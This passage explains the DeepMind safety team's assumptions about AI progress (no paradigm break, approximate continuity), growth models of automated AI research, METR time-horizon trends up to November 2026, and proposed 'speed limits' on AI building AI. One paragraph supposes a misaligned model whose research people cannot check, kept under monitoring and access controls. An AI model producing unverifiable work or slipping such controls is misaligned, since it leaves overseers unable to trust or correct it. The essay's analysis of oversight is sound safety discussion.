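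They argued that a switch to a new method was unlikely because money and trained people were already committed to deep learning. While deep learning keeps producing results, few investors have a reason to fund a long and risky search for an alternative. They also knew of no alternative that was close to competitive. Their examples of a real break were uploaded human brains, which Hanson had expected, and systems that make little use of learning. They acknowledged that rising training costs could make a cheaper method attractive. A trained workforce may also matter less once AI does much of the research, since automated researchers could explore a neglected method without years of retraining.

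If AI progress stalls, much of DeepMind's safety research becomes less relevant, but the danger also shrinks. The danger would remain if a new method replaced current methods, but many of the plans would no longer apply. Shah and colleagues wrote that in that case they would have to fundamentally reconsider their approach.

### Approximate continuity

Their other main assumption, "approximate continuity", is that general capabilities will rise fairly smoothly as computing power, data and research effort increase. It allows for some sudden improvements, but a model should not go from failing completely at a task to doing it reliably in one step. Sudden improvements should also be rare enough for a company to deal with, and should affect a narrow skill rather than everything at once.

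One argument for this is that AI research consists of many separate problems. If solving one of them leaves the others as bottlenecks, a breakthrough does little for overall progress. If overall progress is instead an average over *n* independent lines of research with equal variation, its standard deviation is

*σ* / √*n*

where *σ* is the standard deviation of each line. With 100 lines, the average varies only a tenth as much as each line does. Shah and colleagues also cited AI Impacts' finding that large jumps in other technologies were uncommon. This argument weakens if one change, such as a new training method, affects every line together. They thought this unlikely but did not rule it out.

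They found more direct evidence in broad tests of language models. One study predicted average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the larger model's computing power. Another extrapolated over a tenfold increase in computing power, and its predictions for collections of tests were off by up to 20 points. An error that large could mean predicting that a model will do a job half the time when it actually does it 70% of the time, so the second result is much less reassuring.

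On single tasks, they found only a few cases in which a model went from chance to above 90% in one step. GPT-3 did so on a set of math word problems and GPT-4 on a test designed to trip up language models, each with roughly a tenfold increase in computing power. For much the same reason as Wei, they did not rely heavily on the argument that such jumps come from the scoring rule.

Shah and colleagues also considered specific ways a jump might happen. They took threshold effects most seriously, such as a level of coherent reasoning that unlocks many abilities at once. They thought the effect would probably be small, because other technologies also have thresholds but rarely jump. Another danger is that people outside a lab could discover a technique that makes an already released model much more capable, giving users access to abilities that nobody had tested for safety.

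If approximate continuity fails, the lab can no longer safely put off dealing with later dangers. It would have to be ready for arbitrarily powerful systems to arrive at any time, which Shah and colleagues thought no company could do. If, for example, AI went in a single step from chatbots to systems that make all human work obsolete, they thought developers would very likely miss some major problem.

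They did not list as an assumption that their methods would carry over to newer models. They planned to retest the methods as models improved, and to add monitoring and access controls in case a model was misaligned anyway. This is more cautious than expecting old fixes to keep working. But they also expected aligned AI to eventually help align its successors, and a misaligned model can't be trusted to do this even with those controls, because people may not be able to check its research.

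### Progress measured against effort instead of time

Approximate continuity does not limit how fast capability can rise in calendar time. If AI takes over AI research, capability could rise enormously in a few weeks. Shah and colleagues would not count this as a jump, because research effort would have risen enormously too.

They used a model from economics to show how this might happen. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software and *I* the research effort:

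growth rate of *A* = *θA*^(−*β*)*I*^*λ*

Here *θ* is a constant, *β* measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and *λ* measures how much extra effort helps. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, *I* rises in proportion to *A*. Each doubling of *A* then takes 2^(*β* − *λ*) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if *λ*/*β* is greater than 1.

For chess programs, economists estimated this ratio at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. For several other kinds of software, the median estimate was above 1, but the difference was not statistically significant. If *λ* is 1, a ratio of 0.83 makes each doubling take about 15% longer than the last, and a ratio of 1.2 makes each one about 11% shorter. With a ratio of 1.2 and a first doubling of six months, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into about 55 months, so the model must break down before then.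 Leaving out the computing power needed for experiments also makes the model overestimate growth, while assuming a fixed stock of chips makes it underestimate growth.

Measuring progress against effort helps predict what a given amount of research will produce, but it is less useful to people who need time to notice a problem, discuss it and change course. Shah and colleagues recognized this and proposed using AI to accelerate safety research as well. They expected safety and capabilities research to speed up at similar rates in the near term, because both involve tasks such as running experiments and building datasets, but they did not know whether this would last.

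### Capability trends up to November 2026

The evaluator METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

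Most of the evidence suggests that progress is speeding up without a single large jump. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time for AI time horizons at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, and saw no very large jumps despite much larger training runs. The rate seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, though the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

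Individual steps can still surprise people who follow the trend closely. In January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that that model's successor, released two and a half months after it, had reached about 12 hours. Taken literally, that is a doubling every two months, but the plausible range for the new model was 5.3 to 66 hours.

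Broader measures were steadier. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on Epoch's index of many benchmarks, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend. The record had been rising about 14 points a year, so the gain equals roughly four months of progress, a very small jump by the standards AI Impacts used for other technologies. Within days, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched that score.

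Claude Mythos Preview is a harder case. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but it was unclear how much better the model had become at finding them in practice. The jump was narrow, which approximate continuity allows. Shah and colleagues argued that narrow jumps are less dangerous because an AI's other weaknesses still hold it back. That argument is more reassuring about an AI acting alone than about misuse, because a human hacker can supply the skills the model lacks.

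This progress does not look like the overnight leap that Yudkowsky described in 2008, but it may still be too fast to study. Suppose a lab needs six months to find out whether a safety method works on a new model. During the study, horizons would grow by a factor of about 1.8 if they double every 210 days, or about 3.2 if they double every 3.6 months. At the faster rate, the lab's results would describe a model well behind the current one.

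### AI that does AI research

AI research is where progress is most likely to stay approximately continuous but become too fast to manage. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reported that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

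OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that in October its agents finished without help an estimated 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users among the researchers ran up computing bills of $23,000 a day.

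Such unevenness limits the overall gain, because people still have to do whatever AI does badly. If AI does a share *a* of the work ten times as fast as people, and people do the rest at the usual speed, research speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − *a* + *a*/10)

| Share of work that AI does | Overall speedup |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 |
| 75% | 3.1 |
| 90% | 5.3 |
| 100% | 10 |

Automating the last tenth of the work adds more speed than automating the first half. A company could therefore automate its research at a steady rate, see modest gains for years, and then accelerate sharply as the remaining bottlenecks disappeared. Real research is messier, since experiments need computing power as well as labor.

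Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a METR study suggesting that AI might already be doubling the speed of progress at Anthropic. The estimate is hard for outsiders to judge because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

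DeepMind's hope that safety research will speed up equally may also fail, because models do best where a computer can check the answer. Such tasks are common in capabilities research, but designing a good evaluation, which is itself safety research, takes judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If models remain better at tasks a computer can check than at tasks that need judgment, automation will widen the gap between what AI can do and what researchers know about its safety, even though capability rises smoothly with effort.

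### Slowing AI on purpose

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed him.

On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for frontier AI companies. They would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and audits, and give independent evaluators working inside the company employee-like access, and the government could block risky training. Amodei also wanted a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, under which a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

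He did not want a general pause, which he considered infeasible and undesirable. He thought that AI would bring great benefits, that authoritarian states must not build it first, and that people could build it safely if they slowed down enough. His September plan had combined safety talks with China and continued limits on its access to advanced chips.

In Christiano's 2021 example, research keeps doubling its pace, and all the rounds fit into 12 months. Adding a three-month wait to each round would stretch the first four from 11 months to about 23, and the first ten would take about 42. Generations would then always be at least three months apart, whereas feedback alone would keep shortening the gap.

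The rule does not limit how large each step is. A company could keep working with its existing models during the wait, buy more chips, and then take a bigger step. It could also release many models that each fall just short of "much stronger". The rule therefore needs a good measure of capability. ErnestScribbler's results suggest that researchers can measure the trend better than the level of any one model.

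Anthropic adopted a shorter wait. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop the next one, and that it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. On METR's trend, horizons grow about 9% in 14 days, 46% in 60 days and 77% in 90. Two weeks is enough time to run prepared tests and look for obvious problems, but hardly enough to investigate a surprising result and develop a fix.

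David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to serve their own interests. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, also reports that Amodei's proposals got a chilly reception outside Anthropic. There are obvious grounds for suspicion, because Anthropic had just set the record on Epoch's index, and a leader benefits if rivals have to wait before using stronger models to catch up. Large companies can also afford audits and resident evaluators more easily than small ones.

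On the other hand, the wait would apply most directly to the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, which had already accepted some delay without a law. Anthropic's competitors Altman, Hassabis and Musk also supported the idea of slowing down in September, though they could all gain from rules that keep out newcomers. Whether the law would protect the leaders depends largely on details such as who decides that a model is "much stronger" and whether a company that is still behind the frontier has to wait too.
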